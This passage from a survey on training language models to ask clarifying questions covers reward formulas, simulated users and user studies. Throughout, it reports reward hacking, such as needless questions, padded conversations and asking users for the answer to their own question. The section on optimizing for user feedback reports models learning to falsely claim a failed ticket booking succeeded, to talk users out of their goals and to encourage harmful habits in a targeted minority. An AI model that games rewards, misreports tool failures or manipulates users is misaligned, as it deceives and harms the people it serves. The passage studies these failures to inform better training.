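| CLARITI without the answerability check | 24.4 | 2.5 | 0.341 |
| CLARITI without the relevance weights | 32.0 | 2.2 | 0.390 |
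| None needed: full report | 41.6 | – | – |

CLARITI roughly matched GPT-5's success rate, leading by 1.2 points (three bugs), and asked 41% fewer questions. It recovered three quarters of the success lost by shortening the reports. Of its questions, 26.4% were about error information, compared with 10.2% of GPT-5's.

Still, only about 37% of CLARITI's questions were answerable, so a typical user could answer roughly one of the three. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude from the ablation that unanswerable questions harm the coding agent by cluttering its instructions. But answerability on its own is evidently a poor predictor of success. Removing the answerability check lowered the answerable share by only three points, yet almost eliminated the benefit of asking. The model trained only on examples had a slightly higher answerable share than CLARITI and did no better.

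CLARITI may ask few questions partly because of its reward formula. Each part of the formula is a share or an average, so no list can score higher than its best question asked alone. A single question about error information has a relevance of 0.340, and adding a useful question about software versions lowers the average to about 0.25. The reward therefore favours short lists, even if the coding agent needs more information. The test included only shortened reports, so it doesn't show how often CLARITI would ask needless questions about a complete one.

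### Information self-locking

A reward for correct answers alone can fail to improve a model's questions, so these question scores may still be needed, even though in principle such a reward should eventually reinforce good questions because they lead to correct answers. In *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models on tasks that require questions, including medical diagnosis and working out a user's preferences, and rewarded only the final result. The reward could rise during training while the questions became no more informative, and sometimes less so.

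They call this information self-locking and argue that weakness in either of two skills, choosing questions and using the replies, keeps a model from improving at the other. If a model ignores the replies, a good question doesn't improve its answer and earns no credit. If it asks only poor questions, it gets no practice at using good replies. To test the first half of the explanation, Zou and colleagues kept the models' questions unchanged but had fixed rules or a stronger model interpret the replies. The informativeness of the questions then correlated much more strongly with success.

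In the medical task, replacing every patient reply with "Unknown" cut accuracy from 41.3% to 30.5% before reinforcement learning, but only from 61.0% to 55.5% afterwards. The trained model was better at diagnosis but relied less on the patient's replies, and it was more likely to keep its initial opinion. Someone who saw only the rise in accuracy could easily conclude that the model had learned to take a better history.

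The proposed remedy, AREW, labels turns as helpful or unhelpful. A question is helpful if the reply reveals new evidence. The model also states its confidence in each possible answer after a reply, and that update is helpful if confidence in the correct answer rises. If a conversation has P helpful turns and N unhelpful ones, with at least one of each, the adjusted advantage of turn t is

$$\hat A_t = A_t + \lambda u_t, \qquad u_t = \begin{cases}+1/P & \text{if helpful}\\ -1/N & \text{if unhelpful}\\ 0 & \text{if unlabelled}\end{cases}$$

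If a conversation has two helpful questions and one unhelpful one, each helpful question gains λ/2 and the unhelpful one loses λ. The adjustments always sum to zero, so they move credit between turns without raising the conversation's total reward. A model therefore can't increase the total by splitting one good question into two, as it could if AskBench's turn rewards were summed.

The baselines were rewarded only for the final result. With both kinds of label, Qwen 2.5 7B's success on a hard troubleshooting task rose from 21.3% to 42.3%, and Llama 3.1 8B's on medical diagnosis rose from 63.5% to 70.8%. On one of the preference tasks, Qwen went from 18.3% to 80.3%. Zou and colleagues report improvements in 27 of the 28 settings they tried. Rewarding information gathering therefore produced more correct answers on these tasks, but every task required the model to gather information, so the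 results could not reveal any harm from needless questions.

The largest gain may also be partly due to chance. When Zou and colleagues randomly reversed 10% of the labels on that preference task, success fell to 40.0%, but with 20% reversed it was 65.0%. With half reversed, the labels contain no information, yet success was still well above the baseline, at 30.3%.

They found a different shortcut in simulated customer service for a telephone company, where both the assistant and the user can take steps to fix a fault. When rewarded only for solved cases, the assistant learned to talk users through repairs and used its own tools less. This solved some cases but not those the assistant had to fix itself. AREW raised the average reward from 0.20 to 0.50 over the same number of training steps.

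### Limited budgets and impatient users

Most of these experiments tell the model how many turns it has, or impose a fixed limit. Real users stop answering without warning. M R and colleagues train for this with requests for images, where a user might ask for a family having breakfast and leave out dozens of details. They start from a very detailed description, hide some of its details, and rewrite the rest as a short request. The policy, based on Qwen3 8B, questions a simulated user who knows the full description, then writes its own description for an image generator. The reward is the share of the hidden details that it recovered:

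$$u_{\text{rec}} = \frac{\sum_{i\in H} w_i\,\chi_i(y)}{\sum_{i\in H} w_i}$$

H is the set of hidden details, w_i is the importance of detail i, and χ_i(y) is 1 if the final description y includes that detail and 0 otherwise. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the table's wood might have a weight of 0.8 and the food a weight of 0.4. Asking only about the wood would recover 0.67 of the total weight, compared with 0.33 for asking only about the food.

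The simulated users differ in how many questions they will answer, and the limit is hidden from the policy, so the order of questions matters. If the user were certain to answer two questions, the model could ask about the food first and lose nothing, but if the user may leave after one, it should ask about the wood first. Each question therefore carries a risk even without an explicit penalty, because the user may not answer another.

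M R and colleagues then ran a preregistered study with 76 people and 456 sessions. Participants wrote their own requests, tried to match a reference image, and decided when to stop. The trained assistant helped them get significantly closer to the reference than the untrained one, with significantly fewer questions and less time overall. This is much stronger evidence than a score from a simulated user. But the evidence applies most directly to people who know what they want, since anyone with a reference image can check the colour of the table. Someone with only a rough idea of a picture may find the same questions hard to answer.

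A model trained to use several turns can do worse when the number of turns is limited. On the version of AskBench that allows only one round of questions, the model trained on missing information was right 27.1% of the time, compared with 61.5% when it had three turns. Models without this training did far worse on the one-round version, with Gemini 2.5 Pro right 5.5% of the time. Much of the difference between the models reflects whether they followed this version's rule that the first message contain only questions.

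### Needless questions and extracted answers

Each way of scoring questions has different loopholes. The table is an illustration, not an experimental result. It applies the published formulas to three questions about the child's dose, assuming the simulated user knows her weight, the syrup's strength and the correct dose.

| Score based on | "What does she weigh?" | The same question again | "What dose should I give her?" |
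|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden facts | 1 | 1 | 1 if the hidden text includes the dose |
| Checklist | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Information gain | Positive | About 0 | The highest possible |
| Relevance and answerability | Rewarded | Penalized as a duplicate | Rewarded if the full request includes the dose |

The last column shows the most serious problem. The parent is asking for the dose and can't supply it, but a simulated user with access to the answer can. A policy trained this way could learn to ask users for the answer to their own question, which would work throughout training but fail with real parents.

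Questions of this kind appear in the examples from Huang, Chen and colleagues. For the maths lesson plan, their trained model asked the user, "How can I create a flexible lesson-plan framework", one that adapts to pupils' engagement. Huang and colleagues present this question as incisive, though it is also close to the task the user wanted the model to do. Their simulated user could answer from the hidden procedure and requirements, and the final judge graded the document against those same requirements. A real teacher may well have views on the matter, so the example doesn't prove that the model was extracting answers. But the reward would be the same whether the model was extracting answers or asking for the user's views.

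Li and colleagues try to close this loophole by instructing the simulated user to act as if it doesn't know the answer, never give figures, supply only the one point requested, and push back on vague questions. These rules protect the reward only if the simulator follows them. The checklist is more robust because asking for the answer doesn't match any missing point. CLARITI's simulated user knows only what a real person wrote in a bug report, so the model can extract only information that at least one user knew.

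The checklist can also reward needless questions. Answering before the last turn loses 2 points, even if the answer is right. A pointless question followed by a correct answer scores −0.8 and then 1.0, which is better whether training adds or averages the two scores. The training data contained no complete requests, so a policy could collect these rewards by always asking something first.

A reward for asking at all is the easiest to exploit, because any question earns it. CIGAsk's bonus depends only on whether the model used its "clarify" action, not on what it asked. Li and colleagues found turns in which the model restated the request instead of asking about it, or wrote a question and then made up the user's reply. These failures were about twice as common without the bonus, so the bonus was not their only cause. But in one experiment, a 3B model trained with the bonus and without information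 gain learned to ask about as often as one trained with the full method, and its answers after asking scored close to zero.

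## Rewarding the outcome of the whole conversation

A trainer can reward a whole conversation using only a goal for the simulated user and a way to check whether the conversation reached it, whereas scoring a single question requires a record of what the question should uncover.

In most preference training, annotators read a conversation and rank candidates for only the assistant's next reply. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024; not the Zhang group that reran TruthRL) argue in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that this makes the value of a question hard to judge, because the annotators see neither the user's answer nor what the model does with it. Annotators may therefore prefer a complete answer based on a guess, much as such an answer scored higher on the rubric for the parent's request about paracetamol. Data for scoring whole conversations is also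 scarce, because standard preference datasets mostly compare conversations that differ only in the final turn (*MUSIC*, 2025).

### CollabLLM's reward

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, score a reply by simulating what happens after it. They sample a reply, let a simulated user and the model continue for a few turns, and score the resulting conversation. They repeat this several times and average the scores. The result is the multiturn-aware reward of reply m_j:

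$$\operatorname{MR}(m_j \mid t_j^h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{t_j^f}\left[R^*(t_{1:j}\cup t_j^f \mid g)\right]$$

Here t_j^h is the conversation before the reply, t_{1:j} is the conversation including it, t_j^f is a simulated continuation, and g is the user's goal. The score of a whole conversation t has three terms:

$$R^*(t\mid g) \approx S(\text{Extract}(t), y_g) - \min[\lambda\cdot\text{TokenCount}(t),\,1] + R_{\text{LLM}}(t)$$

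The first term measures task success by comparing the final solution extracted from the conversation with a reference y_g. The second is a penalty, capped at 1, for the tokens the user has to read and write. The third is an LLM judge's rating, from 0 to 1, of how interactive the assistant was.

Simulating every conversation to its end would take too much computation, so a look-ahead window w limits the continuation to w further turns. With w = 0, the reward covers only the conversation up to and including the reply. Wu and colleagues used w = 2 and three continuations per reply, with GPT-4o mini simulating the user. They set λ to 0.0001 for documents and 0.0005 for code and maths.

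In one example from Wu and colleagues, a user wants a Python function that splits a text file into words (tokenizes it) using NLTK, a language-processing library. Reply A, from the untrained model, is a complete function, but it also converts the text to lower case and removes punctuation and common words such as "the", none of which the user requested. Reply B, from the trained model, asks which tokenizer to use, how to handle errors and whether NLTK is installed. The simulated user later objected to A's assumptions, but the final code in that conversation was still wrong. The conversation with B ended in code that passed every test. Wu and colleagues compared how different rewards score the two replies.

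| Reward | Higher score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Judged helpfulness of the reply | A | It looks more complete |
| Immediate task success | Neither | A's code is wrong and B has no code |
| All three terms, w = 0 | B, slightly | It is shorter and more engaging |
| All three terms, w = 2 or 3 | B, by a wide margin | The user's answers lead to correct code |

The next table illustrates the averaging with invented numbers and λ = 0.0005.

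| Continuation | Task success | Tokens | Interactivity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, first | 1 | 700 | 0.8 | 1.45 |
| B, second | 1 | 900 | 0.8 | 1.35 |
| B, third | 0 | 1,000 | 0.7 | 0.20 |
| A, each of three | 0 | 1,000 | 0.3 | −0.20 |

B's reward is 1.00 and A's is −0.20. If all three of B's continuations had failed, its reward would still have been 0.33, because the judge rated its conversations as more interactive. The reward can therefore reinforce a question that doesn't help solve the task.

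### Results with simulated users

Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on three tasks. In each, a simulated user began with a vague request. The user wanted a document resembling an existing online article, a working program, or the answer to a hard maths problem. One version of the model learned to imitate the highest-scoring replies. Another used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the better reply in a pair more likely relative to the worse one. Both learned from conversations generated in advance. Two online versions then continued training on the model's own replies, one with PPO and one with DPO.

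In the table, document scores are BLEU, which measures overlap with the reference text, and code and maths scores are the percentage of problems solved. Interactivity is a judge's rating, rescaled to 0–100. The prompted model is the untrained model with instructions to ask questions and be proactive.

| Model | Document | Code | Maths | Interactivity: document / code / maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
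| Untrained | 32.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 | 46.0 / 22.0 / 44.0 |
| Prompted | 35.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 | 62.0 / 33.7 / 46.0 |
| Imitation | 35.2 | 11.7 | 13.5 | 68.0 / 42.0 / 58.0 |
| PPO | 38.5 | 14.0 | 13.0 | 78.0 / 40.7 / 52.0 |
| Offline DPO | 36.4 | 12.3 | 15.5 | 82.0 / 46.7 / 50.0 |
| Online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 92.0 / 52.0 / 60.0 |

The paper's headline improvement of 18.5% in task performance is the average relative gain of online DPO over the prompted model. The absolute gains are 1.8 points on documents, 2.0 on code and 4.0 on maths. The maths test had 200 problems, so a gain of 4.0 points means eight more solved, which could easily be chance.

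Interactivity rose much more than task success. On documents, online DPO raised similarity from 0.322 to 0.368 on a 0-to-1 scale and interactivity from 0.46 to 0.92. If the training reward roughly tracked these evaluation scores, interactivity contributed about ten times as much to the improvement as document quality did. Under the published instructions for the interactivity judge, only an assistant that "asks all relevant questions" gets the top rating, so a model that asks more will probably score higher.

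In an ablation on the document task, looking ahead one, two or three turns gave better documents, shorter conversations and higher interactivity than the same three-term reward with no lookahead (w = 0). Longer windows generally did better, and Wu and colleagues chose two turns to balance performance against cost. They also tested a reward for immediate task success alone, but not one for eventual task success alone, so their results can't show whether the token and interactivity terms reduce accuracy compared with an answer-only baseline.

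### The user study

Wu and colleagues also recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement. Each participant first made rough notes, then worked with one of three unnamed assistants: the untrained model, the prompted model or CollabLLM. CollabLLM increased satisfaction by 17.6%. People spent 10.4% less time with it than with the untrained model and 15.6% less than with the prompted model, which often asked unnecessary questions. Of CollabLLM's users, 56.9% rated their document very good, compared with 39.3% of the untrained model's users.

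Ratings of the untrained model also declined between the sixth and ninth turns, while those of the other two assistants rose. One participant complained that the untrained model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". CollabLLM's users praised questions that made them think of new things, but one said that its questions covered information they had already given, and that it had too little information about a recent sporting event.

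This is better evidence of usefulness than a simulated user's score, but everyone had to complete at least eight exchanges, so the time saved doesn't show that good questions let people finish in fewer turns. The writers also rated their own documents. A person who enjoyed the conversation may rate the result more generously, and the study had no independent readers to check for this.

### Needless questions and ordinary ability

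Wu and colleagues tested whether the habit of asking questions carries over to new tasks. They took the model they had trained on coding and tested it on Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about short stories. In one story, a child visits the zoo with grandparents, goes home with them and has dinner. The question "Where did they go when they left?" could refer to leaving the zoo or to the grandparents leaving the child.

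| Model | Asked when ambiguous (%) | Answered when clear (%) | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.44 | 95.60 | 55.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 16.26 | 90.40 | 53.33 |
| CollabLLM | 52.84 | 72.32 | 62.58 |

CollabLLM asked in more than half of the ambiguous cases, but it also asked needlessly in 27.7% of the unambiguous ones, up from 9.6%. The average in the last column weights ambiguous and unambiguous cases equally. In actual use, CollabLLM would choose correctly between asking and answering more often than the untrained model only if at least a third of cases were ambiguous. If one case in ten were ambiguous, it would choose correctly 70% of the time, compared with 83% for the untrained model.

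The test measures only this choice and doesn't check whether the answers are right. Wu and colleagues also report no ordinary single-turn benchmark, so it is unknown how the training affects accuracy when the model directly answers complete questions. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026), another paper on multi-turn training, splits school maths problems into instructions that arrive over several turns. It reports that its training preserved the starting model's single-turn performance, but this doesn't show how the trained model compares with one given answer-only training.

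### An independent rerun

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, used CollabLLM's published code to train a different model, Gemma 3 4B, with offline DPO. (This team is separate from the Wang groups in the sections on rubrics.) Document similarity rose from 32.2 to 33.1, which is less than the variation between runs. Maths accuracy stayed at 82.3%, and conversations became slightly shorter. The team did not reproduce the gains of about four points on each task that Wu and colleagues found with offline DPO.

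This is only a partial replication. Wang and colleagues did not rerun the online versions or measure interactivity, and Gemma was already far better at the maths task than Llama. They attribute the result to learning from prepared conversations, which contain no examples of the model recovering from its own mistakes. An early mistake affects the later turns. If a trained policy deviates from the one that generated the conversations by a small amount ε at every turn, their upper bound on the change in reward grows with εH(H+1)/2, where H is the number of turns. For eight turns that is 36ε, though an upper bound doesn't prove that the effect occurs.

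Their own method rewards only the final document or answer and applies GRPO to whole conversations that the policy itself conducts. With an off-the-shelf model simulating the user, it raised maths accuracy to 89.3% but lowered document similarity to 26.1, and the average document conversation grew from 2,470 to 4,000 tokens. Retraining the simulated user raised accuracy to 91.5% and similarity to 34.6. The results of training with outcome rewards thus depend heavily on the model that simulates the user, even though it did not set the reward in this experiment.

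### Preferences based on the next exchange

A simpler way to look ahead is to simulate a single exchange. Zhang and colleagues take questions for which annotators have found several valid answers and treat each answer as a different user. If the model asks a clarifying question, each simulated user replies according to the answer they expect, and the model then answers each of them. The clarifying question's score is the share of users who get the answer they expected. A direct answer is scored against the same users and is preferred if the scores tie.

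If two users mean different kinds of football, asking which one they mean can score 1, while a direct answer scores 0.5. If both mean the same game, a correct direct answer also scores 1 and is preferred because the scores are tied.

The results for Llama 3 8B below are F1 scores for agreement with the expected answers on AmbigQA, a set of 1,960 factual questions.

| Training | Asks | Clear questions | Ambiguous questions | All |
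|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers only | Never | 31.2 | 19.2 | 24.8 |
| Imitating example questions | Always | 37.6 | 26.5 | 31.5 |
| Adding scores for the question alone | Always | 36.2 | 26.7 | 30.9 |
| Adding scores after the user's reply | Always | 42.9 | 31.7 | 36.5 |
| Choosing whether to ask, scored after the reply | 57% of the time | 35.2 | 25.1 | 29.1 |

The third row uses a reward model trained on 3.8 million preferences between single replies. Using it made the questions no more useful than imitation had. Scoring after the user's reply added 5 points. With Llama 2, the single-reply scores did help, but less than the look-ahead scores.

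The gains on clear questions are suspicious, because there should be little to clarify. Zhang and colleagues suggest that asking questions can help a model recall correct answers in general. But the simulated user knows the expected answer, and its replies could hint at it even though the researchers discarded any that contained it. The model that could choose whether to ask or answer was also poor at recognizing ambiguity. With Llama 2, its choices matched human labels 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices with the same rate of asking.

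### Charging for the user's effort

CollabLLM's token penalty treats all text alike, but a short question can demand a lot of work. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, estimate that work directly. Their agent gets a vague request, uses tools to complete the task, and can ask a simulated user who knows the original, precise request. The reward for the whole session is

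$$R = R_{\text{task}} + R_{\text{effort}} + R_{\text{preference}}$$

A question counts as low effort if the user can answer it from the precise request. A question that the user considers but can't answer lowers the reward by 0.1, and one that would require research, such as reading the program's code, lowers it by 0.5. If every question is low effort, the agent gains 0.05. The last term adds another 0.05 if the agent fully complies with the user's stated preferences about interaction, such as asking only at the start, and deducts for violations.

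One baseline in the experiments could ask questions but was rewarded only for the task. The software task is to locate the functions responsible for a bug, and the research task is to answer a hard question by searching documents. Each cell shows the software result, then the research result, as percentages.

| Training of Seed-OSS-36B | Task score | Sessions with only low user effort | Sessions that followed preferences |
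|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6 / 18.2 | 43.7 / 37.6 | 69.1 / 64.8 |
| Task reward only | 56.8 / 25.5 | 42.5 / 39.6 | 57.4 / 48.2 |
| All three rewards | 56.3 / 26.6 | 75.6 / 47.7 | 89.3 / 76.9 |

The extra rewards lowered performance by half a point on the software task and raised it by about a point on the research task, which had only 100 test questions. Training on task success alone made the agent worse at following preferences than it was before training. In a run without the effort term, the agent increasingly asked questions that were hard or impossible for the user to answer.

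After training on vague requests and a few precise ones, the agent's success at full software repairs from precise reports fell slightly, from 55.8% to about 53%. Part of this drop may be because the agent was trained only to locate bugs. Sun and colleagues don't give the task-only model's result on the same test.

They also had 33 programmers work with three agents on 100 software tasks. Users rated the trained agent 3.75 overall, the untrained one 3.45 and GPT-5 3.79. The trained agent asked questions in 98% of sessions, and users considered the number about right in 79%. It resolved 71% of problems, compared with 70% for the untrained agent and 85% for GPT-5, so its higher rating than the untrained agent's probably reflects the interaction more than the repairs. Some users complained about generic or excessive questions, and about an agent that went in circles when they couldn't supply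 a detail. The trained agent also asked real users more high-effort questions than the other agents, although such questions had been rare in simulation.

The published formula weakens its own incentives by limiting each session's reward to between 0 and 1 before computing advantages. A session that scores 0 on the task gets no further penalty for burdening the user, and a fully successful one gains nothing from the two bonuses.

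Some newer systems more directly reward how the user feels. *ProPerSim* (2025) trains a home assistant to make well-timed suggestions, using a simulated resident's satisfaction as the training signal. *CollabBench* (2026) combines rewards for efficiency and emotional quality in cooperative games. DeepSeek-V3.1 both plays the teammate and judges the emotional quality.

### What a satisfaction score invites

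Under CollabLLM's formula with λ = 0.0005, a reply that raises judged interactivity by 0.1 can add up to 200 tokens to the conversation before the length penalty cancels the gain. With λ = 0.0001, it can add up to 1,000. The penalty stops growing once it reaches 1, which happens at 2,000 tokens for code and maths, so a model could prolong a conversation past that length without increasing the penalty. After training, the average maths conversation contained 2,370 tokens from the model alone.

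Policies also learned this kind of behaviour in two other studies. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a policy talked to a simulated user, and its reward was the average score of its replies. It learned to put several questions in one reply and to present questions as lists of options, as it had when trained on single replies. Adding turns did not prevent this, because the reward model still scored how each reply looked. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) reports unnecessary clarifying questions, repeated affirmation and very long replies when a small language model judged the dialogue. These tricks worked less well on a much stronger judge that was not used in training.

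A model can win a user's approval more easily through flattery than through a long conversation. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trains a reward model to predict when users of a live assistant will respond with a heart. Across ten model updates, its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts. But the paper warns that this score mainly captures positive tone, and recommends using it only alongside checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

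Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens without such checks. They repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B on conversations that simulated users had rated as especially good or bad. In one setting, the model tries to book a ticket and the booking tool returns an error, which the user can't see. Users reacted badly to being told about the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. It also learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This replaces the user's goal with one that is easier to satisfy, even though it takes the form of a clarifying question that leaves the choice to the user.

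In another setting, users discussed personal problems, and only some of them rewarded the model for encouraging harmful habits. Even when these users were 2% of the total, the model learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encourage their harmful habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. An average satisfaction score would not show this. The trained models often did no worse than the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

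The remedies worked only partly. Mixing in safety data had little effect on harmful advice, even when it made up 75% of the training data. When a second model removed conversations it judged harmful, the policy stopped lying about bookings but steered more users away from making them, which was harder for the second model to detect.

These experiments show that a safety-trained model can learn deception from ratings alone, but all the users were simulated, and the researchers designed the settings to reward manipulation. The conversations lasted only one or two turns. Training over as many as ten was too unstable to increase the harm further, so the experiments don't show what happens when a reward for a long conversation is optimized well.

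A task-success term removes some of these incentives. CollabLLM's training fixes the goal before the conversation starts, so a model that talks the user into a different article scores lower on similarity to the reference. Similarly, a program that checked the airline's records would give no credit for a ticket that was never booked. But when the booking tool fails every time, the honest reply earns no credit for success either, so replies differ only in their satisfaction scores. The task-success term also requires a goal that a program can check, which live users don't supply.

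The token penalty discourages padding and needless exchanges. It has little effect on flattery, because a ten-token compliment lowers the reward by only 0.005 at CollabLLM's higher penalty rate. The penalty can even strengthen the incentive to steer users, since persuading a traveller to stay home may end the conversation sooner than helping them find another flight.

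## Simulated users as training partners

As the rerun of CollabLLM showed, a simulated user can change what a model learns even if it has no part in the reward.

During training, the simulator's instructions contain a goal that the policy can't see, such as finding the right dose of paracetamol for a child who weighs 12 kilograms. The simulator writes the first message and answers each of the policy's replies until it ends the conversation or reaches a turn limit. A judge or a program then scores the conversation, and the update changes the policy but usually not the simulator.

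The simulator therefore determines which situations the policy practises. If the simulated parent always states the child's weight at the start, the policy never needs to ask for it. If the parent answers "Can you tell me more?" with the weight, the strength of the syrup and a list of allergies, the policy learns that a vague question is enough. If the parent accepts any dose, the policy gets no practice at recovering from a mistake.

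### Prompted and fine-tuned users

Developers usually build a simulator by prompting an instruction-tuned model to play a user, as Wu and colleagues did for CollabLLM. This needs no data from real people. But instruction-tuned models are trained to be helpful and explicit, and they stay that way when they play a user. Starting the conversation with a real person's message or adding a persona, such as an impatient customer, can make the role-play more realistic.

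The alternative is to fine-tune a model on real conversations between people and assistants, training it to predict the person's next message instead of the assistant's. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) built such a simulator from WildChat, a large collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. Another model first summarized what each person wanted, so the simulator learned to write messages that fit a given goal.

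In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) found that these two approaches have opposite weaknesses. They split each goal into details, counted how many the simulator conveyed, and ran three detectors that estimate whether a real person wrote the messages. GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted to play the user, conveyed 80% of the details on average but passed as human on at least one detector in only 10% of conversations. The simulator from Suh and colleagues passed in 41% of conversations but conveyed only 61% of the details.

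Prompted models also reveal too much too early. Real users gave 56% of the details in their first message, while two prompted models gave 70% to 77%. A policy trained with the prompted models has less information left to gather, so training gives it less incentive to ask questions.

### How simulators differ from people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The tasks came from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent with access to a company's database handles customers' requests about flights or online orders. A language model normally plays the customer, but in this study people also played the role.

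Their User-Sim Index is the average of six scores out of 100. Four cover the user's behaviour, and each of these averages several measures. If a measure has the value H for people and M for the simulator, its score is

$$\mathrm{Dice} = \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H}\times 100$$

For example, if people expressed uncertainty in 20% of their messages and a simulator did so in 5%, the score would be 2 × 5/25 × 100 = 40. Another score compares how often the agent succeeds with simulated and real users on tasks of similar difficulty. The last score compares the ratings that simulated and real users give the agent afterwards.

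The table shows DeepSeek-V3.1, which had the highest index of all the simulators, and UserLM-8B, an earlier model fine-tuned on WildChat. The first column compares groups of people with one another.

| Score | People | DeepSeek-V3.1, prompted | UserLM-8B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 30.8 |
| Information given at a time | 97.9 | 86.6 | 50.8 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 56.8 |
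| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 80.0 |
| Agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 | 86.0 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 67.4 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 62.0 |

The best simulator differed from people most in communication style. Simulators in general were too uniform and cooperative, gave complete information early and showed little real uncertainty. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course without objecting. They also rated the agent too favourably. GPT-5.1's overall ratings were too high by 18% of the scale, and its ratings of how human the agent seemed were too high by 55%.

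If the user's satisfaction counts towards the reward, the agent can be rewarded for a wrong booking when the simulated user goes along with its errors. Even if a program checks the booking instead, the simulated user doesn't object to the errors, so the agent misses a chance to correct them.

UserLM-8B's low index suggests that training on real messages doesn't produce a realistic simulated user in every setting. Its training data came from open-ended chats, whereas τ-bench customers have specific orders and must deal with company policies. Even a prompted Qwen 2.5 7B had a higher index, at 69.5. The people in this study were also playing assigned customers, so the index measures similarity to people acting out a task. Real customers with their own money at stake might behave differently.

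These differences also change how hard the task is. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested the same agent, GPT-5.5, with different users. The agent succeeded in 64% of τ-bench conversations with real users, 82% to 84% with three frontier models playing the user, and only about 48% with two small general-purpose models. A poor simulator can therefore make an agent look either better or worse than it is.

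### Rewarding the simulator for realism

Reinforcement learning can train the simulator as well as the assistant. Gul and colleagues used it to make a fine-tuned simulator convey its whole goal without losing its natural style. Their simulator, UserLM-2.0, starts from Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on WildChat users' messages, and GRPO then trains it in conversations with a fixed assistant. The reward is

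$$r = r_{\text{quality}}\times\left(r_{\text{coverage}} + r_{\text{naturalness}} + r_{\text{termination}}\right)$$

| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| Quality | 0 if the simulator copies its instructions, repeats an earlier message word for word or starts answering as the assistant; otherwise 1 |
| Coverage | The share of the goal's details that it conveys |
| Naturalness | 1 if a small classifier thinks a real user probably wrote the messages; otherwise 0 |
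| Termination | +0.2 for ending the conversation once it has conveyed every detail, −0.2 for ending it sooner, 0 for never ending it |

A simulator that conveys three of four details, passes as a real user and then leaves too soon scores 0.75 + 1 − 0.2 = 1.55. If it conveys all four before it leaves, it scores 2.2. To discourage the simulator from reciting its instructions, the researchers give it only a general version of the goal, while the judge that scores coverage has the full list of details.

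The naturalness reward is a kind of Turing test, and a simulator can exploit it much as a policy exploits a judge. When the classifier stayed fixed, the simulator reached the maximum naturalness reward within 75 steps by writing longer messages in fewer turns. Gul and colleagues therefore retrain the classifier every 25 steps on a mixture of the simulator's newest and older conversations. The final model fooled at least one of the three detectors in 72% of conversations, compared with 11% for a simulator trained with a fixed classifier. Using a prompted language model as the judge of naturalness gave 14% or 25%, depending on how the judge compared the messages. These simulators all did worse than one trained with no naturalness reward, which reached 42%.

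Gul and colleagues count a conversation as valid if it passes the quality check, ends, conveys at least 80% of the details and passes as human on at least one detector. UserLM-2.0 met this standard in 46.2% of conversations, compared with 27.8% for the fine-tuned model it started from and 14.1% for the best earlier simulator, from Suh and colleagues. Real users met it in 80.2%. For goals with seven details, the rates were 13% for UserLM-2.0 and 82% for real users.

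UserLM-2.0's gain over its starting model comes mostly from conveying more details and ending conversations properly. Two of the detectors rated it less natural than the starting model. One of these, trained separately to recognize each simulator, gave UserLM-2.0's messages an average probability of 9% of being real, compared with 25% for the starting model. A general-purpose detector of AI text rated UserLM-2.0 more natural, and because passing one detector is enough, the overall pass rate still rose slightly, from 68% to 72%.

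Phan and colleagues directly reward their simulator, also called MIMESIS, for difficult behaviour. The simulator first learns from human conversations. It then learns to write a private thought before each message by training on 2,155 conversations in which users had recorded why they sent each message and what they thought of the replies. The researchers used GPT-5.6 to derive 13 behaviours of real users from these same conversations. The most common was judging an answer by a standard the user had never stated. Others include adding requirements late, relying on a false premise and refusing to answer a clarifying question.

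One of the simulator's 24 reinforcement learning tasks consists of customer-service conversations, and in two thirds of these it has to show an assigned behaviour. A judge scores how clearly it shows the behaviour (e), how well it times it (p), how natural the conversation is (n) and how well it fits the facts of the task (c):

$$r = \frac{2.0e + 1.5p + 1.0n + 0.5c}{5.0}$$

The reward is halved if the simulator describes the behaviour instead of acting it out. Consistency with the facts of the task has only a tenth of the weight, so a simulator could score 0.9 by performing the behaviour perfectly while contradicting them. An agent might then fail because the simulated user had changed the facts, and training would penalize whatever the agent had done.

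Phan and colleagues tested MIMESIS as a training partner by training one agent with it as the user and another with GPT-5.5. They then evaluated both agents with nine simulators that neither had trained with. The agent trained with MIMESIS averaged 29.5 over eight environments, compared with 26.1 for the other, and scored 1.5 to 4.6 points higher with each of the nine simulators. Giving it extra feedback based on MIMESIS's private thoughts raised its average to 31.1. All nine test users were language models, so these results show transfer between simulators but not to people.

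### The Berkeley experiment

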